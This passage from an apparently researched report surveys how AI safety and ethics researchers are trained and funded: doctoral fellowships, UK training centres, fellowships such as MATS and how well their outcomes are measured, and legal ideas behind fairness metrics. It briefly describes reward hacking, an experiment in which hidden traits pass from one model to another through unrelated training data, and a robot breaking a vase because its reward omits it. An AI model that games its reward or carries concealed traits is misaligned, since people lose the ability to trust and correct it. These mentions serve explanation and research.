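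The centre also gave students their first research experience before they began doctorates elsewhere. Cynthia Chen went from an internship there to ETH Zurich, and Lauro Langosco went to Cambridge, where Krueger had started a group. A new group can depend heavily on one person, and Krueger has since moved to Montreal.

### Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship

Many doctoral students in computer science are paid from a supervisor's grant, so they work on whatever the grant is for. A scholarship paid for the student's sake gives them more choice. Open Philanthropy began one in 2018, with a stipend of $40,000 a year and another $10,000 a year for research costs, according to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The funder's own pages, also called Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, list five classes and none after 2022:

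| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 |

The total is about $8.7 million for about 40 students, less than a third of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. The number of applicants doubled between 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 about one in 80 to 100 succeeded.

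The number of fellows in 2021 is uncertain because Open Philanthropy reports four but profiles five. An earlier announcement from Good Ventures listed five fellows and a cost of $1.3 million. The later cost figure is lower by roughly the cost of one fellowship, so one student probably gave up the award.

Open Philanthropy looked for students who wanted to make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research, but it let them decide what research to do on those effects. The first class included Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots to learn without making dangerous mistakes, and Ruth Fong, who studied what happens inside neural networks. It also included Noam Brown, who had built the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker.

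Some of the fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety, worked on fairness, which the ethics community would have considered part of its own field. Moritz Hardt, who had helped to organise the Montreal workshop, advised two of the eight students in the 2019 class, one in the 2020 class and one in the 2021 class. The 2021 student, Meena Jagadeesan, studied how to keep a decision fair when it passes through several stages. Hardt and Steinhardt were two of her three supervisors.

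The money was concentrated at a few universities. Of the 41 students whom Open Philanthropy profiled, 23 were at Berkeley or Stanford. The strongest applicants may simply have been there, but this concentration did little to help newcomers at other universities find colleagues.

### The Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute named its doctoral fellowship after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. It also refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five doctoral programmes, which helps students who have not yet found a university.

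The institute lists 17 fellows, with eight in the first class in 2022 and two or three in each class since. (An older copy of the list puts Yawen Duan, now in the class of 2026, in the class of 2023.) Five of the first eight also appear in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class because the two funders split those students' costs equally. The two programmes have supported a little over 50 doctoral students, with those five counted once.

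The Buterin fellowship is much narrower in subject than Open Philanthropy's, since applicants must study existential risks from AI or ways to reduce them. The institute says that work to stop programs like COMPAS from discriminating by race is valuable but qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Some of Hardt's students who won Open Philanthropy's fellowship might therefore have struggled to win this one.

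Fellows must also promise to give half their pay to charity if they join a company that is racing to build AI as capable as people and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. The promise covers jobs they take within two years of finishing the fellowship, including jobs on safety teams, and applies to bonuses and stock options. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among these companies.

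The institute wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, and the promise makes company jobs less tempting without ruling them out. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer, so half of that salary would still be about two and a half times the stipend. A more serious objection is that safety teams inside companies can study models before release. If their work prevents accidents, discouraging good people from joining them could make AI less safe. The institute asks students to accept its view on this before they start the fellowship.

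A scholarship does not by itself provide a student with a supervisor. Applicants for the Future of Life Institute's separate postdoctoral fellowship need a mentor, usually a professor, who promises in writing to support their research, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*.

### What the fellows did next

The institute lists a later post for only one fellow, Zhijing Jin, who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Among other former fellows, Adam Gleave founded the safety laboratory FAR.AI, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Chris Maddison, from Open Philanthropy's 2018 class, became a professor at Toronto and soon supervised Dami Choi, who joined the 2020 class.

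Other fellows went on to make AI more capable. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which builds language models, and Brown joined OpenAI, where he worked on reasoning models. Open Philanthropy had given its fellows a broad mandate, which allowed this work.

These careers are weak evidence that the money made much difference. Both programmes chose from many applicants, and students good enough to win would often have done well without the award. A fairer test would compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but neither funder appears to have published such a comparison.

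### Britain's doctoral centres

In February 2019 the British government's research funder, UKRI, announced a much larger programme. The University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI* (2019) describes 16 centres at 14 universities, which were to train 1,000 doctoral students in AI. UKRI promised £100 million, the universities £23 million and outside partners £78 million in money or services, or about £200,000 per student in total. Two of the centres focused mainly on safety, trust or accountability.

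King's College London and Imperial College London run the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. According to the centre's *PhD programme*, its students work on symbolic AI, in which a system reasons with explicit statements that people can read. For example, a hospital robot might have a rule never to block a fire exit, and a separate program could check every planned route against that rule. Students also train in the philosophy and ethics of AI and do a group project with companies.

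The most powerful systems built since 2019 are neural networks, which have no such list of rules to inspect, so the centre's methods are harder to apply to them directly. But ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also depends on explicit models and proofs, so people with this training may be well placed to work on it.

### A degree for engineers, programmers and social scientists

The Bath centre, ART-AI, recruits a wider range of students, from computer science, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Its director called its intended graduates "specialists with perspectives". The centre began in April 2019 with £6.9 million from UKRI, according to ART-AI, and planned to train at least 60 students. Its partners included Rolls-Royce, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England.

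The doctorate takes four years and begins with a year of courses that leads to a master's degree in research. ART-AI requires students to take specialist courses in their own discipline and introductory ones in the other two. A sociologist could study research methods for social science, learn to program and take a course on robotics. Everyone also takes four compulsory units:

| Compulsory unit | Where it fits |
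|---|---|
| Humans and intelligent machines | A taught course shared by all the disciplines |
| AI challenge | Work on a problem set during the first year |
| Interdisciplinary research preparation | Preparation for a thesis that draws on more than one discipline |
| Interdisciplinary thesis formulation report | The plan for the thesis itself |

The University of Bath's *Department of Computer Science Programme Catalogue 2023/4* (2023) lists a doctoral programme with 60 credits of taught units and a 30-credit thesis plan. Students need 60% overall to go on to the research. Those who leave before the doctorate can receive a certificate, a diploma or a master's degree.

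ART-AI told applicants in 2022 that most students who go on a placement with a partner organisation do so in their second or third year, for up to six months at a time. Placements are optional, but ART-AI reported that six of the nine students who started in 2019 had been on one by 2022.

ART-AI reported that the intake grew from nine to 18 in September 2021, when more than 250 people applied. About one in 14 got a place, which is very competitive, though much less so than Open Philanthropy's fellowship in the same year.

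The first students submitted their theses in the academic year 2023–24. ART-AI recently congratulated 11 new doctors from its first three intakes. Catriona Gray wrote about knowledge, value and risk in AI governance, Dan Beechey about explaining the decisions of systems that learn by trial and error, and Jack McKinlay about aligning decisions with values. Other theses apply AI to artificial limbs, ageing brains and the management of naval sensors. Judging by their titles, about half of the 11 theses are mainly about making AI safe, fair or understandable. Counting all the centre's graduates as ethics or safety researchers would therefore overstate the number, though an engineer who builds artificial limbs may well use what the courses taught.

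### Ethics in computer science courses

Ordinary courses can reach thousands of students a year, far more than the few dozen reached by doctoral programmes. At Harvard, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons created Embedded EthiCS, in which philosophers teach sessions in existing computer science courses. For instance, just after students in a machine learning class have learned to calculate error rates, a session could cover which kind of error a risk score should avoid.

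Ethics sessions within computer science courses reach students who would never choose an ethics course, and they present moral questions as part of designing a program. However, one or two sessions cannot teach someone to do research in ethics. Their effect is also hard to measure, since an end-of-term survey can show whether students found a session useful but not whether it will change the software they build five years later.

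Solon Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan wrote a textbook for longer courses, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, and put it online for free before MIT Press published it in 2023. It covers the conflict between definitions of fairness, American discrimination law, ways to test for discrimination, and when an institution should use automated decisions at all. Lecturers previously had to gather this material from the journals of four disciplines.

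Hendrycks published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024. Universities including Stanford and Harvard have since taught courses on AI safety. Material on the newest models goes out of date quickly, but older problems such as reward hacking are still useful for teaching because students can reproduce them in small programs.

Master's degrees suit people who want to change career without spending four or five years on it. Cambridge has offered a part-time master's in AI ethics and society since 2021, aimed largely at people who already have jobs. Open Philanthropy continued to support graduate study after its AI fellowship ended, offering to pay for individual master's and doctoral students through its *Career development and transition funding*.

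### Places in 2026

Students have more courses and supervisors to choose from in 2026 than a decade earlier, but some of the best-known scholarships have stopped. The Future of Life Institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for starting again. The pause also covers its postdoctoral awards and its doctoral fellowships on US-China relations over AI, according to the institute's *Fellowships*. It affects students who would have applied this year to begin in 2027, but not fellows who already have awards.

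In Britain, UKRI paid for five annual intakes at the Bath centre, the last in 2023, according to ART-AI. The centre has continued since then. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI)* records an intake in 2025, and ART-AI's *UKRI CDT in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI* advertises seminars through the autumn of 2026.

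Meroño Peñuela announced 12 funded places at the London centre for September 2022. The centre later offered at least four "aligned" places, whose holders join its activities but are funded from elsewhere, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now*. King's College London has also set up a successor, described in its *STaR-AI*, that covers the social effects of AI as well as technical methods.

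Newer funders have replaced some of the lost scholarships. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, chose its first doctoral fellows in 2025. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications, about as many as Open Philanthropy received for its first class.

### Is a doctorate worth the time?

Open Philanthropy chose its first fellows in May 2018, a month before OpenAI released the first GPT model. By the fifth year of their funding, ChatGPT was in public use. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, and nobody knows which of today's problems will still matter then.

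People who expect AI to match human abilities soon object to a doctorate mainly because it takes too long. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects this within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish one. On that view, a student should take a job or a short fellowship now. Someone who thinks AI will take 15 years to reach that point has much less reason to hurry, because they would still have ten years after a doctorate to use what they had learned.

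The other common objection to university training is limited computing power. Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could train a competitive language model on a handful of graphics processors, but training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000. Gleave, who took the academic route himself, says university computer science "is not structured to support that". Supervisors do not have this equipment for their students to use, and companies keep the inner workings of their best models private.

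How much this matters depends on the thesis. A student studying how a company's newest model behaves during training needs access that only the company can give. A student developing a way to detect hidden faults can often start with a smaller model that anyone can download, and leave others to test the method on larger ones. An audit of hiring software or a study of discrimination law may need very little computing. According to Transformer, access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

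A good research topic can also stay relevant as models change. Fong began studying how neural networks work internally when they were mostly used to recognise images. She could not have chosen the topic with today's language models in mind, but it applied to them too. This field, interpretability, has since become the largest subject among safety papers at the main machine learning conferences.

The most reliable benefit universities offer is the freedom to do research that might reflect badly on a company. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Doctoral students have to satisfy a supervisor and examiners, who do not usually lose money when a thesis finds a fault in a product. Non-profit laboratories offer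 some of the same freedom with better pay, though many rely on the same few donors.

A doctorate also teaches skills that the safety community has sometimes lacked. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual conferences, a common answer was that they did not know how to write machine learning papers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. A supervisor who knows the older literature can prevent that, and peer reviewers can catch some of what the supervisor misses, although reviews are often poor and some reviewers now have ChatGPT write them.

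The case for doctoral study is stronger for the field than for any one student. Saphra says that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that universities have no shortage of people who want to study it. Those students need supervisors, most of whom need doctorates. If every promising researcher left for a company at 23, universities would soon have too few people to teach new researchers.

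I think a doctorate makes most sense when a student's research question does not depend on access to a particular company's models and the supervisor already works on it. It makes less sense as a way to get a first job in safety, since shorter and cheaper routes now exist. At Bath, students who change their minds can leave early with a master's degree.

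## How do research fellowships train newcomers, and do they work?

Research fellowships are a much quicker way into AI safety than a doctorate. They also let newcomers train under researchers at companies and small non-profits, which do not award degrees but employ many of the people best able to supervise research on advanced AI. A fellow spends a few months on a project under a mentor, usually for pay, and both find out fairly quickly whether the fellow is good at research.

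Employers also use fellowships to decide whom to hire. MATS, the best-known fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. They said they trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a respected colleague's, more than credentials, job interviews or even publications.

### From an introductory course to a job

A programmer who wants to leave a software company for AI safety might start with BlueDot Impact, a non-profit whose students read set texts and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. Getting in used to be fairly easy. The 2022 alignment course offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants and cost £440 per student to run.

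Maya would then need practical skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, takes about 30 people at a time and teaches them to build neural networks and examine what happens inside them. Afterwards she could probably reproduce a published experiment, and at MATS she would run her first one of her own with a mentor's help. If the project went well, the mentor might hire her or recommend her to someone else.

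Few careers follow this order. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analysed 647 current and former fellows at nine programmes and found that only 12% had done another fellowship beforehand. Seven people had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. Some people do several programmes. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, Jazon Szabo had a doctorate in alignment and had done fellowships at LASR Labs and MATS when he joined ERA, a Cambridge programme.

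### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS (2026) dates its start to late 2021 and counts more than 500 researchers and 100 mentors since then. The letters first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Anyone could apply from the summer of 2022, when a third of applicants got in. It soon became much harder:

| Cohort | Applicants | Places offered | Acceptance rate |
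|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | not published | not published | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | not published | about 100 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

The rate for 2025 includes people who never finished applying. Among those who completed every stage, it was about 7%.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis, describes the selection process for the summer 2026 round. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly fell short. It then scored the rest against written criteria, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 people to an interview or a work test and ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

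For experimental work, the score combined research skills (*R*), technical skills (*T*) and soft skills (*S*):

score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

MATS also reduced the research score, *R*, for applicants whose experience was in a field far from the projects they wanted. An applicant with 60 for research, 90 for technical skills and 70 for soft skills would score 72 overall if her research was directly relevant. If it was in a distant field, MATS would multiply the 60 by 0.6, reducing her total to 60. The formula therefore favours people who have already worked on similar problems, although MATS does not require experience in AI safety.

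Applying can take a lot of unpaid time. One applicant, yeedrag (2025), reported in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* that a MATS application took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors, and didn't lead to an offer. MATS shortened the first form for the following summer, but applicants who advance still take further tests.

### Twelve weeks and an extension

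MATS's summer 2026 cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026*. Most fellows worked in Berkeley and the rest mainly in London. The largest group of mentors began with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere proposed projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and from the second week each project had a main mentor.

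A mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and answers questions in between. A research manager employed by MATS helps with stalled projects and career plans. Fellows write a research plan partway through and present their results at the end. They can then apply for six to 12 more months of funding, and MATS decides based on the mentor's support and an anonymous review of their work. About three-quarters stay on, so the average fellow spends more time in the extension than in the original programme.

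MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour in summer 2023 to $30 the next winter, after many former fellows said they would have come for less. The savings paid for about 18 more places. According to MATS, fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. The winter 2027 cohort will receive $6,400 a month, or about $40 an hour.

In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three. Its subjects now include biosecurity and founding organisations, and some fellows do no research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for junior grantmakers, who help the field's largest funder investigate applications and plan new grants.

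### Other fellowships

Programmes differ widely in cost, length and the people they want:

| Programme | Participants | Details |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | People trying out research in teams | Began in 2018; runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year |
| SPAR | Part-time researchers | Remote and without a stipend; about 300 people in one recent round |
| LASR Labs | Technical researchers | 12 to 16 people at a time in London |
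| Anthropic Fellows Program | Engineers and researchers | Funding and mentors; new cohorts in May and July 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Researchers and practitioners from outside OpenAI | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, in Berkeley or remote |
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | People moving into AI policy | Includes senior fellows |
| PIBBSS | Researchers from fields such as biology and social science | Applies their knowledge to AI safety |
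| Tarbell Fellowship | Journalists | Prepares them to report on AI |

Some fellows are well into their careers. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior US Army official who helped write the Defense Department's first rules for AI-enabled weapons.

AI companies can offer fellows their own researchers as mentors, but they do not always give them access to internal systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* says that OpenAI's fellows receive a stipend, mentoring and credits for using its models, but have no access to its internal systems. Each fellow must produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper or a dataset.

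Anthropic's fellows have produced well-known research. In one experiment described by Anthropic, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Undesirable traits also passed from teacher to student, even after careful filtering of the data, but only when both had started from the same base model. A developer who trains one model on another's output might therefore pass on a fault that no one can see in the data.

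*Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40% later joined Anthropic as employees. The papers are good evidence that fellows can do serious research within months. The hiring figure shows how useful the programme is to Anthropic, but some of those fellows might have joined Anthropic or another safety team anyway.

### What MATS's 80% figure leaves out

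MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. Its website now gives the first figure as 75% for alumni who finished before 2026. The newer group includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the programme got worse.

To know what MATS achieved, one would also need to know how many of the same people would have entered the field without it. Suppose a fellowship has 2,000 applicants for 100 places, and its selectors find people so able and determined that 70 of the 100 would have found safety work anyway. The fellowship helps another ten to get there:

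| Group | People | Later in safety work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| The same people without the fellowship | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Applicants who just missed a place | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All other rejected applicants | 1,800 | 312 | 17% |

If 80 of a fellowship's 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety, it can truthfully advertise a success rate of 80%. But if 70 of the 100 would have found safety work without the fellowship, its effect is ten percentage points. If only 30 would have, the effect is 50 points.

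Comparing fellows with all 1,900 rejected applicants, of whom only 380 (20%) entered the field, would make the fellowship look six times as effective as it was. Most of the gap between the two groups existed before the fellowship began, because the selectors had picked the strongest applicants.

Even the figure of ten extra researchers may overstate the benefit to the field. If four of them took jobs that employers would otherwise have given to equally good candidates, the field gained only six.

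MATS selects people who are already committed. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the 2026 application asked people to rank the risks of AI and scored them higher the closer they came to a reference answer. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have been doing otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. They would probably have kept looking for another way into the field.

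### What evidence exists

BlueDot has better evidence than most about what its students would have done without its course. Its staff read the applications of the 342 people who got places in 2022 and judged that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later they counted 123 who were, so 105 people had entered the field. Of these, 85 had already said they wanted to, and 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot thinks most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course.

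The figure of 20 people is more believable than 123, but it still doesn't measure the course's effect. Some of the 20 might have changed their minds because of ChatGPT, which came out later that year, and some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans without help. BlueDot's newer claim, that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, is harder to interpret because BlueDot has not defined such roles.

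When MATS surveyed its alumni, 46% responded, and 78% of those said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two answers that differ greatly in confidence, and alumni with good results may have been more willing to reply. Individual cases can be more persuasive, such as that of Marius Hobbhahn, who says that Apollo Research, the model-testing organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS.

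In a later MATS survey about how the programme had helped, alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping employers recognise good people, which can save employers time even when a fellow learns little.

As of 2026, none of 17 well-known programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and ARENA, had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants, and only two had reported the response rate for the survey behind their results. AI Safety Camp, one of the cheapest, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including a warning that its participants might have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's results in detail but has not published its findings. ML4Good, which runs short training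 courses, plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### A fairer comparison

As with doctoral fellowships, the simplest way to improve on existing studies would be to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The 63 people on MATS's waiting list in summer 2026 would be a good group to follow, since each had been ranked by at least one mentor. Researchers could check public profiles after 18 months to see who had a safety job, when they got it and what they had published. When they got the job matters because MATS says its main aim is to get people into the field sooner, including people who would have entered it eventually.

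Selection at MATS is uncertain enough to make this comparison fairly trustworthy. In three cohorts studied by MATS (2026), the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A commercial programming test helped to predict who got in but did not predict those ratings. The test may still have been useful for screening out weaker applicants, because nearly everyone who was rated had done well enough to be chosen. If scores predict performance this poorly, an applicant just below the cut-off is probably about as good as one just above it.

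One cohort would be too small to measure the effect reliably, though. Suppose 80% of the 126 people with offers and 70% of the 63 on the waiting list found safety jobs. With groups of this size, chance could easily shift the gap by 13 points in either direction, so a true effect of ten points would be hard to distinguish from none. Pooling five such cohorts would reduce the margin to about six points, but the smaller programmes would have to combine their records to reach that size.

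Some applicants who narrowly missed a place would join another fellowship or return to MATS later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The comparison would therefore show what MATS adds beyond a person's next-best option. That would help a funder choose between programmes but be weaker evidence about fellowships in general.

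A study of borderline applicants would provide little evidence about how a fellowship affects the strongest fellows, who are far above the cut-off. This matters if, as some organisers think, two or three people in a cohort account for most of its value. But exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so their achievements do not show that it made a large difference.

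A lottery among similarly good applicants would give stronger evidence. MATS's leaders object that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and that results would take six to 18 months in a field that may have little time left. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do, which would not affect future cohorts.

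### Mentors, managers, founders or jobs?

Whether the field needs more fellowships depends on what is holding it back. In 2023–24 MATS thought the main limit was mentors' time, and 95% of its mentors said that taking another fellow would slow their own research. But for its winter 2026 cohort MATS accepted only 27% of the people who offered to mentor. Plenty of people seem willing to mentor, though those who meet MATS's standards may be scarce.

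Employers are also short of experienced people. According to interviews by MATS, organisations have money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they choose people who can already work alone. AI tools may make this worse. Interviewees said that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would notice. They also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS chose whom to interview and describes the findings as impressions, but the explanation makes sense.

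Yet many experienced people cannot get into the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' work in technology, law, policy and other fields called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Employers seem to want seniority within AI safety, or at least experience combined with good knowledge of the field, which few people have.

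Fellowships also have reason to train managers and organisers. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an earlier report based on 31 interviews, divided people into Connectors, who start new lines of research; Iterators, who run experiments; and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. Organisations with ten to 30 staff especially wanted Amplifiers, while large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators. MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the neglected opportunity. A good research manager can make several researchers more productive, but most fellowships select for research ability and would turn such a person away.

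The argument for supporting founders is that each new organisation creates jobs. Applications to MATS were growing by about 80% a year, far faster than the field, so existing organisations were not keeping up with demand. However, a shortage of supervisors could also explain the slow growth, and no incubator seems to have published evidence that good founders are scarce.

One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the workforce that McAleese counted in 2025. If 80% of them found safety jobs, the field would need at least 1,600 entry-level openings. A workforce of 1,100 growing by 30% a year adds about 330 jobs, and even one of 3,000 adds only 900. People leaving their jobs would create some more openings, and some fellows will still be students or will be counted twice because they did two fellowships. Even so, most programmes seem unlikely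 to match MATS's reported success rate.

The shortage of supervisors may explain the shortage of entry-level jobs, because an organisation that cannot supervise beginners does not advertise posts for them. If so, another fellowship for beginners would mostly add to the number of people looking for these jobs, while one that trained research managers could help more of them get hired. Employers could test this by publishing how long their vacancies stay open, how many suitable people apply and why searches fail, but hardly any have done so.

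## What have law, sociology, philosophy and other disciplines contributed?

Computer scientists took one of their most common measures of fairness from disparate impact, a concept in American employment law. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral shuts out one group more than another and the employer has no good enough reason for it. In the 1960s Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests to decide who could have its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power in 1971 without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

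In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting such cases, the four-fifths rule, which Pymetrics' auditors later applied to its software. If a firm interviews 120 of its 200 white applicants and 42 of its 100 Black applicants, the rates are 60% and 42%, and the ratio between them is 0.70. Because that is below 0.80, officials would normally treat it as a sign of disparate impact. If the firm interviewed seven more Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.82 and the firm would pass.

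The agencies did not mean the ratio to settle a case. When there are few applicants, one hire can change it greatly. A firm that hires three of five white applicants and one of four Black applicants has a ratio of 0.42, and hiring one more Black applicant would raise it to 0.83. The ratio can also obscure a real gap at a large employer. If a national chain hires 50% of 10,000 white applicants and 45% of 10,000 Black applicants, its ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold, but chance alone would almost never produce such a difference.

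A low ratio is also only the first step in the argument. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) described the next steps to the federal commission that enforces the law. The employer can answer that its practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer while discriminating less.

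### Hiring software that predicts too well

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, applied employment law to software that learns from past records whom to hire. The California Law Review published it in 2016. Barocas, who co-organised the Montreal workshop on fairness, took his doctorate in media and communication, and Selbst designed electronic circuits before he went to law school. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell placed the paper at the intersection of a philosophical tradition at New York University and a technical one at Princeton.

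Their testimony describes step by step how such software is made. A developer first has to define a "good" employee in terms that a computer can measure. Long service and high sales are both reasonable definitions, but one may exclude far more women or older people than the other. The developer then needs examples, which can reflect old prejudices. If a firm has always turned down graduates of women's colleges, software trained on its decisions will learn to do the same.

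Even accurate software can put some racial groups at a disadvantage. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Because many American neighbourhoods are mostly white or mostly Black, distance can stand in for race. Evolv left distance out of its predictions, though other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely a fact must correlate with race before it becomes suspect, or how useful it must be before an employer may rely on it anyway.

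The law gives workers weak protection against software that reproduces existing inequality. Employers can defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, which is what developers build this software to do. A worker can challenge a faulty model, but a court may uphold one that accurately reflects an unequal society.

Other scholars were more hopeful. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* is written as a ruling by the supreme court of an imaginary state, Zootopia. The judges require an employer to explain why its model's scores correlate with good work, not only to show that they do. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) pointed out that human decisions are often too ambiguous for a court to tell whether anyone discriminated. An investigator can rerun a program with one fact changed, which is impossible with a manager's judgement, as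 long as the law makes the employer keep the program and its data.

### How the rule became a metric

In 2015 five computer scientists, including Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, expressed the four-fifths rule mathematically in "Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact". They defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less between two groups' selection rates. They also proposed a way to "repair" data that could lead to disparate impact. Suppose a score of 80 on an aptitude test puts someone ahead of 90% of her group, while in another group a score of 70 does the same. The repair gives both people the same score, perhaps 75. People keep their order within their own group, but their scores no longer reveal which group they belong to.

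Programmers could use this ratio, unlike a legal doctrine, to check a program before anyone relied on it. Software packages such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 now calculate it under the name "disparate impact".

But the ratio covers only the first step of a legal case. It doesn't measure whether the job requires what the employer tests for, or whether a fairer test exists. The firm with 300 applicants could pass by interviewing seven more Black applicants whom it had no intention of hiring, or fail because of a test that the work plainly requires. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied because they had heard how the firm treats people like them. Watkins, McKenna and Chen made the general complaint in the title of a 2022 paper, "The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact".

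The metric may also remain in use after much of the enforcement behind it ends. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, though his order could not repeal the statute.

Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, still defended turning such ideas into formulas, because doing so can make people state the beliefs and values behind a project. This defence is good for a team that argues over which formula to use, but much weaker for a programmer who downloads one ready-made.

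### Contracts that leave things out

AI safety researchers borrowed the idea of incomplete contracts from law and economics. In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared a machine's reward function to an employment contract. The robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* breaks a vase because its reward function gives the vase no value. A removal worker's contract probably doesn't mention vases either, but she walks round them because she knows that a court would read a duty of care into the contract, that her employer would be angry, and that people generally don't break other people's things.

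Economists have long accepted that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and some of what matters is too hard to measure or prove in court. Contracts work anyway because laws and customs fill the gaps. A designer who keeps adding penalties to an AI system's reward function is trying to specify everything in advance, which economists have given up expecting of contracts between people.

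Economists had also found that a strong reward for the measurable part of a job can do harm. A teacher paid entirely by test results will neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, designers could make a machine pursue a score less hard when they know the score is incomplete.

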